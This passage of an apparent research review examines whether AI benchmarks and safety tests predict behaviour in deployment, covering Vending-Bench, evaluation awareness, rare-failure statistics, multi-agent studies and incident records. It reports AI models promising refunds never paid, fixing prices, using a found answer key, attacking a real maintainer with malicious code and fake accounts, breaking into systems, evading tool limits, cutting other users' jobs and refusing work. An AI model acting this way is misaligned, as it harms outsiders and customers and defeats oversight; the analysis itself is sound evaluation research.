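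Claude's failure to stop offering discounts is the closest parallel to the behavior of Shallice and Burgess's patients. An employee asked why Claude gave Anthropic staff a discount when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claude agreed that this was a problem and said it would end the discounts, but offered them again within days. The patients also failed to act on their intentions, but Claude's failure may have had a different cause, because its customers kept asking for discounts and Anthropic trains its models to be helpful.

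Vending-Bench would have been a poor guide to the shop's profits. An earlier Claude model had more than quadrupled its money in the simulation, where customers responded to prices but didn't haggle. This is only one comparison, between two different models, but it shows how a lifelike test can leave out something as important as haggling.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic had switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and added tools for tracking customers, stock and costs. It also made the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. A second agent, appointed as chief executive, was less useful. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and the two agents sometimes chatted through the night. Anthropic thought the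 procedures had helped a great deal, but because it had also changed the model and the tools, the results don't show how much each change contributed.

Models have also become much better at the simulation. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a revised version. Andon Labs found that the model had promised customers refunds it never paid and tried to fix prices with competing agents. The score counted only money, so this behaviour could raise it, even though a real owner would have had good reason to dismiss a manager who behaved this way.

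### Planning, memory, context or grading

An agent that fails a long task might have planned badly, lost track of something, lacked information or been graded unreasonably. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened, but some of the tests provide other evidence.

In Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between when a run started to fail and when the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, became full. A full context window therefore doesn't explain most of the collapses, even though the agents couldn't fit a whole run in the window. An agent can still be wrong about a delivery when the correct date is in its context window.

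In about 44% of failures to complete a task on ShellBench, the agent had found the information it needed but left it out of the finished work. About 51% of all such failures involved leaving out information, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. So missing information isn't the main explanation here, either. The agent may have lost track of the detail or decided that it wasn't important. Or the grader may have required something that the user wouldn't have cared about, as happened with some of the doctors' treatment plans in *First, do NOHARM*. Asking users to regrade the same work would help to show which of these happened.

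When OpenAI's researchers shortened GDPval requests, GPT-5 had to work out more of what the client wanted, and its results got worse. This is better evidence that context matters than a comparison between two benchmarks, because the researchers changed little except the amount of explanation. But people also work more slowly without context. In METR's comparison, outsiders took longer than maintainers. A fair test of how well an agent handles a vague request would give the same request to a new employee.

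The evidence about planning is weaker. Trent reports that agents on Agents' Last Exam often chose the wrong strategy or gave up early, and claimed success when files were missing. These descriptions are based on records of failed runs, where one mistake can look like several. An agent that doesn't know a field well will also plan badly in it. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem with their adding task, which needed no plan, but models still made mistakes as it went on.

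ClawBench, which Trent also describes, sends agents to 144 live websites to do things like book appointments, and blocks the final request so that nothing is bought. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, whereas similar models manage 65% to 75% on controlled copies of websites. Some of the live sites blocked agents for behaving like bots, which could happen even to an agent that planned perfectly. In other cases the agent reached the last step but wouldn't take it.

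Repeating a task can help narrow down the causes of failure. If an agent completes a task once, it must have had enough skill and information, so a later failure on the same task probably comes from how it went about the work that time. Rubio-Licht reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on ShellBench fell from 75% to 49% on repeated testing. Those figures fit its 62.5% average best if it completed 75% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 49% every time. On that reading, it completed about a quarter of the tasks in some attempts but not others. It never completed another quarter, which could be due to a lack of skill, missing information or a faulty grader.

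## Whether safety tests predict behaviour in use

Tests of long jobs measure whether an agent can finish the work, while many safety tests measure whether it will do something harmful when it has the chance, such as lie to a customer or break into someone's computer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, calls this a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what models can do. No number of harmless runs can show that a model will never cause harm. The harmful act may be too rare to appear in a test, or the model may avoid it because it recognises that it is being tested.

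### Clean results and rare failures

Suppose a model does something harmful in a share *p* of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 test runs without a failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, 1,000 clean runs therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, but not lower ones. A model with a 0.3% failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million tasks.

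If a test finds no failures in *n* runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ *n*. To rule out a rate above one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure.

Real test runs are seldom independent, which makes the limit less certain. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 through 300 simulated cybersecurity exercises and never saw it attempt a full attack on an outsider. The formula gives an upper limit of 1%. But the 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If the model always does the same thing in the same scenario, there are only 100 independent runs, and the limit rises to 3%. Even the 3% limit applies only to scenarios like those tested. Thousands more runs of the same 100 scenarios would reveal little about situations the testers hadn't thought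 of.

Some serious failures are much rarer than 0.3%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of catching at least one. But the rate depends heavily on the setup. All three incidents, and a fourth that Anthropic found later, happened in tests from the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration gave Claude internet access although its instructions said it had none.

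### How often models recognise tests

Even a huge number of runs can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on this from AI companies. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, looked like benchmark questions. It guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it, which raised its capability score.

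Models don't always say when they recognise a test, so transcripts alone can't show how often it happens. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report published with the model on its abilities and safety test results, describes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. The model said it might be in a test in about 9% of the transcripts. Anthropic's researchers have also looked for signs of recognition in models' internal activity, and found them on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of a destructive-coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations from users who had opted in.

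*The Evaluation Differential* treats these figures as evidence that models recognise tests much more often than they say so. That is probably right, but the 9% doesn't seem to come from the same test as the other figures, so we can't use them to tell how large the difference is. UK AISI's researchers made a closer comparison within a single test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave that answer 45% of the time. The question may have suggested the idea in some cases.

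### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that writes "this is a test" might have behaved the same way if it had not recognised the test. To find out, researchers have to change whether the model recognises the test and see whether its behaviour changes.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. The model covertly broke rules more often when they suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. Recognising a test can therefore make a model behave better, at least in those tests. In the same work, training against covert behaviour reduced it but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

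Companies have published less evidence of this kind about their newest models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that, in 43% of transcripts from an automated behaviour audit, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. An AI judge scored each transcript after an investigator had examined the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the card for not estimating how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. The audit would make the model look too safe if treating the situation as a test mostly made it more careful, or too dangerous if it mostly became careless because nothing seemed real.

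The "evaluation differential" in the title of Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues' paper is a measure of this effect:

differential = rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions − rate in conditions like ordinary use.

In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If other evidence indicates that the differential (the test rate minus the rate in use) is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%. The developer's claim is then false, even though the test rate was half the claimed limit.

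An average score can't show whether a model behaves differently on prompts that look like tests than on ordinary ones, even if the test includes both. Suppose half the prompts look like tests and half look like ordinary use. One model behaves safely on every test-like prompt and on none of the ordinary ones, while another behaves safely on half of each. Both score 50%, but only the first model's behaviour depends on the kind of prompt. A safety test made up entirely of test-like prompts provides even less information, because it doesn't sample ordinary conditions.

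The main weakness of this method is that researchers have to create the "ordinary" conditions. If the model recognises those as a test too, the measured difference will be close to zero, even if the model behaves very differently in real use. Replaying real conversations may help, but some tasks, such as competitive benchmarks, exist only as tests.

Behaviour can also differ between tests and use when the model hasn't recognised that it is being tested. UK AISI found a gap of 24 percentage points in sycophancy between prompts phrased as questions and prompts that weren't. A test made only of questions could therefore misrepresent how the model responds to people who make statements.

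### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case of a model misbehaving outside the intended limits of a test comes from a "capture the flag" exercise that UK AISI ran in July 2026. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had access to the real internet, and the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

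Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of them, out of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

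During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. This could have been an honest mistake, since much of the exercise was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the run with different information.

When a run gets very long, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued from the new summary with simulated tools and no internet access. In separate runs, the researchers stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer.

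With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 clarifications, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

A tester who only asked questions would have concluded that Mythos 5 understood the limits and would respect them. In this situation, its answers were almost useless for predicting its actions. Prohibiting the action directly worked much better than giving the model facts from which it could have worked out the same rule, but three failures in 25 is still a high rate when each failure is an attack on a stranger.

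The replays also give reason to doubt that Mythos 5 attacked simply because it thought nobody was real. Järviniemi and colleagues found many bad arguments in its answers about the maintainer. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training had favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they lacked the training data to check this.

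Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and behaviour in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### The same behaviour in other scenarios

One incident can't show how common a behaviour is, so UK AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises with different details. Each began with a message about earlier failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

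| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
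| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but apparently for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be hard to carry out. If this reasoning determined their behaviour, GPT-5.5 might attack in an environment where attacks are easier, and Opus 5.5 would be less likely to.

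The 60% for Mythos 5 comes from new scenarios meant to provoke attacks on outsiders, so it does not estimate how often the model would attack them in ordinary cybersecurity work. In the original runs, it took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 21% of cases. The tests also left out the filters that come with Anthropic's general-release models, so they measured the model without a product's normal protections.

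Two models with similar average safety ratings can behave very differently in one kind of situation. In June, before the incident, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 rated it and Opus 4.8 as roughly comparable in alignment, and ahead of most earlier Claude models. In UK AISI's scenarios, however, Mythos 5 attempted the attack more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. The true difference may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further otherwise.

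### Why newer models scored better

Anthropic's later models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 but were much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so they may have become safer, better at spotting tests, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their results can't settle the question.

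In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning correctly described the tool results as fabricated. A model may be more likely to attack people it treats as imaginary, so Astra's score of 32% could be too high as a guide to real use. A model that treats the scenario as an ethics test may be less likely to attack, which would make its score too low. The term "test recognition" covers both cases, even though they could shift a score in opposite directions.

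More realistic tests would make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested, but they can also be more dangerous. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given models internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, it tightened those controls and began monitoring runs as they happen. A fully simulated internet protects people outside the test, but GPT-6 Astra's comments show that a strong model can easily notice the simulation.

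### What alignment benchmarks leave out

Most published alignment benchmarks are much simpler than these exercises. They give a model a fixed prompt and score its reply for qualities such as truthfulness. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests aren't enough to support claims about how a system behaves in use.

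Two medical tools could run the same model in different ways. One could pass a user's question about a drug interaction to the model and return the first answer. The other could make the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second tool would be safer, but a benchmark that tests only the model would give both the same score.

The researchers also audited 16 benchmarks to see what they score. Two coders who weren't authors of the paper rated each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight features of real interaction, such as clarifying vague requests and remembering facts about the user. Their ratings agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

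None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether a model's output helps users check it, for example by citing sources or pointing out what is uncertain. Of the 11 in the main audit, only τ-bench got even partial credit for letting users control how the model reaches an answer. Four benchmarks measured interaction, but mostly different parts of it. For instance, one covered personal context and another covered how people and models repair misunderstandings.

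A benchmark can take its prompts from real use while its scoring still leaves out most of what happened there. Arena-Hard's prompts were filtered from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' replies, but Arena-Hard scored zero on three features for which Chatbot Arena had received partial credit.

The 16 benchmarks were a selection of influential ones, not a random sample, and the coders gave no credit for features that a benchmark covered only incidentally. The audit also can't show that adding the missing features would make scores predict real behaviour better, because it didn't compare scores with outcomes in use.

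A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that testing the model alone isn't enough. The researchers put three models in four setups, from a plain chatbot to one with explicit instructions to help users check the answers. Blinded coders then rated 180 transcripts. The instructions gave one model the maximum rating for helping users check answers, up from a lower rating without them, but had no measurable effect on another model's rating. A safeguard that works with one model therefore needs retesting when a company switches to another.

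### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly use several agents together, but usually test their models' alignment one agent at a time. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks, using five Claude models. For the software tasks, each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to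 give up to reduce the cost.

The team's program caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and about one with Sonnet 4.6.

In another task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview dropped three points, while the other four models dropped 12 to 17. Neither a model's single-agent result nor the size of its drop on one task reliably predicted how a team would do on another. Anthropic had described Mythos Preview in April as apparently the best-aligned model it had released.

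Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it, perhaps because each had been given only one part. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to about four points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. However, the AI model that identified the behaviours from transcripts knew how each program had scored, which could have influenced its judgements even though it had to quote evidence. The explanation also worked less well for the recommender.

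Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write a safety document brought most teams close to single-agent results. Group chats and ordinary code reviews didn't reliably help. The study treats the single agent's choice as the right one. That is reasonable when a missed case means a death, but more debatable when the choice is between news stories. The study also used only Claude models.

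*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared these groups with a single agent that served everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings. The groups got worse overall results in every setting, even when the agents could message each other. With Claude Opus 5, for example, the group got 30% of the best possible value from a shared computing budget, while the single agent got 64%.

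Groups of agents also did much worse when information arrived in pieces. In the clinic, agents had to find urgent patients an appointment and rebook the patients they displaced. When each urgent patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded 92.8% of the time, close to the single agent's 96.8%. When the facts came in over several calls, the groups succeeded 56.9% of the time and the single agent 92.6%. A test that put all the facts in one call would have missed most of the gap between the groups and the single agent.

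Most of these failures were poor coordination rather than harmful intent or rule-breaking. Some were closer to a safety problem. About four to seven times per run, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' computing jobs without asking, while Opus 5 never did. Better instructions could remove the groups' disadvantage. In the clinic, they raised Opus 5 groups' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Both studies compared simulated setups with each other, so they show that team behaviour can't be inferred from single-agent tests, but not how often teams cause trouble in real organisations.

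### Real faults that safety tests have found

Test recognition and rare failures are mostly reasons to doubt a good safety result. A bad result is harder to dismiss, because a model that attacks an outsider in a simulation is capable of choosing that action under at least some conditions, whatever the rate in ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* similarly argues that a large differential undermines claims about how common a behaviour is, but not the claim that it occurred under the test conditions.

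Developers can act on such findings before customers use a model. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in tests run before the model's public release, it attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Järviniemi and colleagues' table also shows different results for models with similar general ratings.

The system card for Mythos 5 had given the model a favourable overall rating, but it had also warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity suggested it was aware of crossing a line. This warning was the part of the card that best matched what happened in July, and someone who read only the overall rating would have missed it.

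Tests can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and found none of the misbehaviour they were testing for, but they did find frequent refusals to do the work. The refusals are a useful result even if the models recognised the test, because customers may run into them too.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discounting bad behaviour when a model says that its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated. OpenAI has also found that its models reason about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use, where the work is real. At 100,000 tasks a day, that would be 760 tasks in which a model might act as if its actions had no real consequences.

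## Records of deployed systems and comparisons across models

Records of what AI systems do in deployment avoid one problem with safety tests, because nobody has to build a simulation that the model can't distinguish from real use. But the records depend on someone's choice of which events to record and publish, and there is rarely a comparison group.

### A collection of failures

Mondal and Bhardwaj base much of their argument on 28 cases: nine from education, six from software engineering, nine from healthcare and four from law. In the clearest ones, people used a convenient measure in place of what they cared about. For example, one health algorithm predicted how much patients would cost, and its users treated the resulting score as a measure of how much care those patients needed. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Without this bias,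 46.5% of the patients automatically enrolled in extra care would have been Black, instead of 17.7%.

The paper gives no rule for choosing the cases, and all 28 are failures. It gives the number of cases as 24, 25 and 28 in different places. Some entries describe a worry rather than a measured failure, such as the one on AI-written summaries, which says only that they "plausibly" weaken students' memory. Others concern much simpler systems than today's chatbots, such as hospital alarms and a score for screening tenants. The entry on the company Epic's sepsis warning system is confusing, because the main text says it missed 67% of sepsis cases, while the appendix says outside researchers found its performance "high or reasonable".

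A list of failures among high-scoring products can't show whether a benchmark is useful. Suppose 100 products score high on a benchmark and 100 score low, and 28 of the high-scoring products fail in use. The benchmark is a good guide if 80 of the low-scoring products also fail, but it doesn't help predict failure if only 28 of them do. The list would contain the same 28 failures in both cases.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) also argues that good scores are necessary but not sufficient for predicting performance in use. It attributes the problem more to unstated assumptions than to badly designed benchmarks. One such assumption is that a proxy, such as predicted cost, rises and falls with the real outcome. No benchmark can establish whether this is true, because that requires data on the real outcome from both successful and failed systems.

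### Calls from clinicians and from patients

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study of 307,038 calls, which the report describes as real interactions. The study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025), tested four versions of a telephone agent from Hippocratic AI. The agent educates patients, follows up with them and handles administration, but doesn't diagnose. The 6,234 American clinicians who evaluated the calls were nearly all nurses. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the first version to 96.79%, 98.75% and 99.38% in the next three.

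The calls in this study were with clinicians, although its title suggests they were with patients. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, explains that the clinicians talked to the agent before deployment and flagged anything that concerned them. The company's nurses reviewed the flags, and doctors decided the difficult cases. The study was therefore a very large and fairly realistic test, but a nurse probably knows which symptoms to mention, while participants in the Oxford trial often didn't. The method could also miss errors that the clinician on the call didn't notice.

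The later paper gives somewhat different results for what seems to be the same study. It reports 306,965 interactions and a final rate of 99.58%. It also reports that 0.33% of the early version's advice risked severe harm, whereas the original abstract gives a starting figure of 0.06%.

The same paper reports that in June 2025 the third version made harmless errors in about 0.5% of connected calls with real patients. In testing, the final version's advice was wrong 0.62% or 0.42% of the time, depending on which account is right. The test seems to have predicted the error rate in use quite well, but this is only one product, and the company measured both rates itself. The live figure also counts only harmless errors, while the test figures count all incorrect advice.

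The test is less informative about rare, severe errors. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the fall in severe-harm errors to 0.00% as "complete elimination" of the risk. But by the 3 ÷ *n* rule, even 307,038 calls without such an error would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 100,000. The company has used the agent in more than ten million patient calls, and at that rate about 100 of them would contain advice that risked severe harm. The actual upper limit on the rate is higher, because the 307,038 calls were split between four versions.

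Patient ratings can also mislead because many patients don't give one. In one pilot, the agent contacted 1,627 people who had agreed to calls about preparing for a colonoscopy. Only 460 rated it, and 65.9% of those gave it 9 or 10 out of 10. That is about 303 people, or 19% of those contacted. The 1,167 who didn't rate it may have liked it just as much, or they may have hung up because they found it annoying.

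### Incident reports and missing denominators

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their models doing things they shouldn't have. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also introduced a process for raising safety issues internally. A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

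Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. They came from tests and the company's own use of Claude, so they don't show how often Claude does such things when customers use it.

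These incidents are weaker evidence of blind spots in safety testing than they may seem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses the more serious cybersecurity incidents, including the one at UK AISI, where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. It attributes them partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's tests had already found both faults, and earlier system cards described them, but these findings hadn't led the company to prevent what happened when a model with those faults got access to the internet.

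The rate of incidents depends on which total they are divided by. After its first search found three break-ins by Claude and missed a fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents | Rate |
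|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet (first search) | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged for signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The first rate is more than 2,500 times the last, although both describe nearly the same events. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so including them makes break-ins look extremely rare. The first rate is more relevant to someone running cybersecurity tests with internet access. None of the three applies to use by customers, because all the incidents happened in tests with the usual cyber safeguards turned off.

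A list of incidents without a denominator doesn't give a rate. The number of incidents listed also depends on how hard a company looks and how much it publishes. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will probably find more incidents than one that waits for complaints, even if its models are safer. If serious incidents take months to come to light, the most recent months will also look safer than they were.

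### Storm tracks and injury crashes

Two other AI systems have much clearer records in use. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI forecasts since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model is on average as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry compared the model's forecasts with the center's official ones for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about equally well.

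Waymo's driverless cars had travelled more than 270 million miles by June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Both outcomes are much easier to score than, say, the value of legal advice. A storm's path is usually known within days, and the forecast doesn't affect it. Competing forecasters predict the same storms, so none of them gets an easier set. Developers can also test a model on past storms using the same measure that will be used to score it next season, so its test results are less likely to differ from its performance in use. Injury crashes are harder to compare, but they leave records and can be counted per mile driven.

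Legal advice has none of these advantages. A client may not find out for years whether a contract was sound, and a good outcome may be due more to the client than to the advice. Usually, no other client with the same problem got different advice, so the results can't be compared.

Waymo's comparison could still be confounded, meaning that something other than the system differs between the groups and affects the outcome. If its cars drove on safer roads than people do, they would have fewer crashes without driving any better. Waymo therefore compares them with human drivers in similar conditions, but the result depends on how well it chose those conditions.

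A good average on one outcome can also leave out other problems. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, so these events don't add to its injury figures.

### Models that do well on many tests

None of these records shows whether a customer who chooses a higher-scoring model will get better results. The best argument for benchmarks is that models that do well on one usually do well on others. If the scores reflect something general about a model, they could rank models correctly for real work even when they overstate how well every model will perform.

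Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how far a single number could summarise a model. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They gave each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The predicted score is

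score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model's predicted score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, sets the scale, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted WinoGrande score is 83%. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93%. On a harder benchmark, the same difference in capability could produce a much larger difference in scores.

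On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number explained an average of 81% of the variance, compared with the 4% that tests and ratings of executive function typically shared in Toplak and colleagues' review. This comparison somewhat favors the benchmarks because the researchers fitted the scale to the same scores it explained, and the models differed greatly in ability.

A better check is to predict something that wasn't used to build the scale. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that had METR time horizons to fit a formula relating horizon to capability, then tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. Their formula implies horizons of about 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5, close to METR's 2026 estimates of 3.5 minutes and 3.6 hours.

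Single benchmarks were less reliable predictors of a model's horizon. The 18 with enough data explained a median of 62% of the variance. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified scores were less accurate than guessing the average horizon for every model. Buyers should therefore give more weight to a model's results across many benchmarks than to its score on any one.

Some models depart from the general pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Someone who needs a model to interpret images could choose badly by looking only at the overall score.

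### Choosing between models of the same age

Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so nearly any two benchmarks will rank GPT-5 above GPT-4. But buyers usually want to know which of several recent models to use, and those are much closer in ability.

When the paper came out, the ten best models were within about 0.2 capability units of one another, or about four months of progress at the rate the leading models were improving. The notable models listed in the paper, from Claude 2.0 to GPT-5, span 1.25 units. The spread among the top ten is 0.16 times as wide, so their capabilities have about 2.6% (0.16²) as much variance.

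Out of every 100 units of variance in (log) time horizons, about 85 come from capability and 15 from everything else. If the relation and the other sources of variation stay the same among the top ten, capability contributes only 85 × 0.026, or 2.2 units, while everything else still contributes 15. Capability would then explain 2.2 ÷ 17.2, or about 13%, of the variance among those ten models. The true figure could be higher, because models from the same period may also be more alike in other ways, but the 85% doesn't apply to close rivals. Wang, Baumann and colleagues found the same problem among nearly tied models, which API and chatbot scores ranked quite differently.

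### Scores and results for users

A time horizon is also a test result. Ho and colleagues say their rankings broadly match what people find when using the models, but they didn't measure users' results. There is therefore much better evidence that benchmarks agree with one another than that they predict users' results.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured users' results in the Oxford trial, but the trial's three models are too few to show whether higher-scoring models help users more. Even if benchmark scores were unrelated to how much the models helped, they would rank three models correctly by chance one time in six.

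Companies could compare many more models by looking at their own records, but confounding would be a serious problem. Suppose a company has 100 strong teams, which finish 80% of their projects on time, and 100 weak ones, which finish 50%. The choice of model makes no difference. If 90 of the strong teams and 30 of the weak ones pay for the highest-scoring model, and all teams do the same number of projects, its users will finish

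(90 × 80% + 30 × 50%) ÷ 120 = 72.5%

of their projects on time. The other teams, ten strong and 70 weak, will finish about 54%. The best-scoring model would seem to add almost 19 percentage points without helping anyone.

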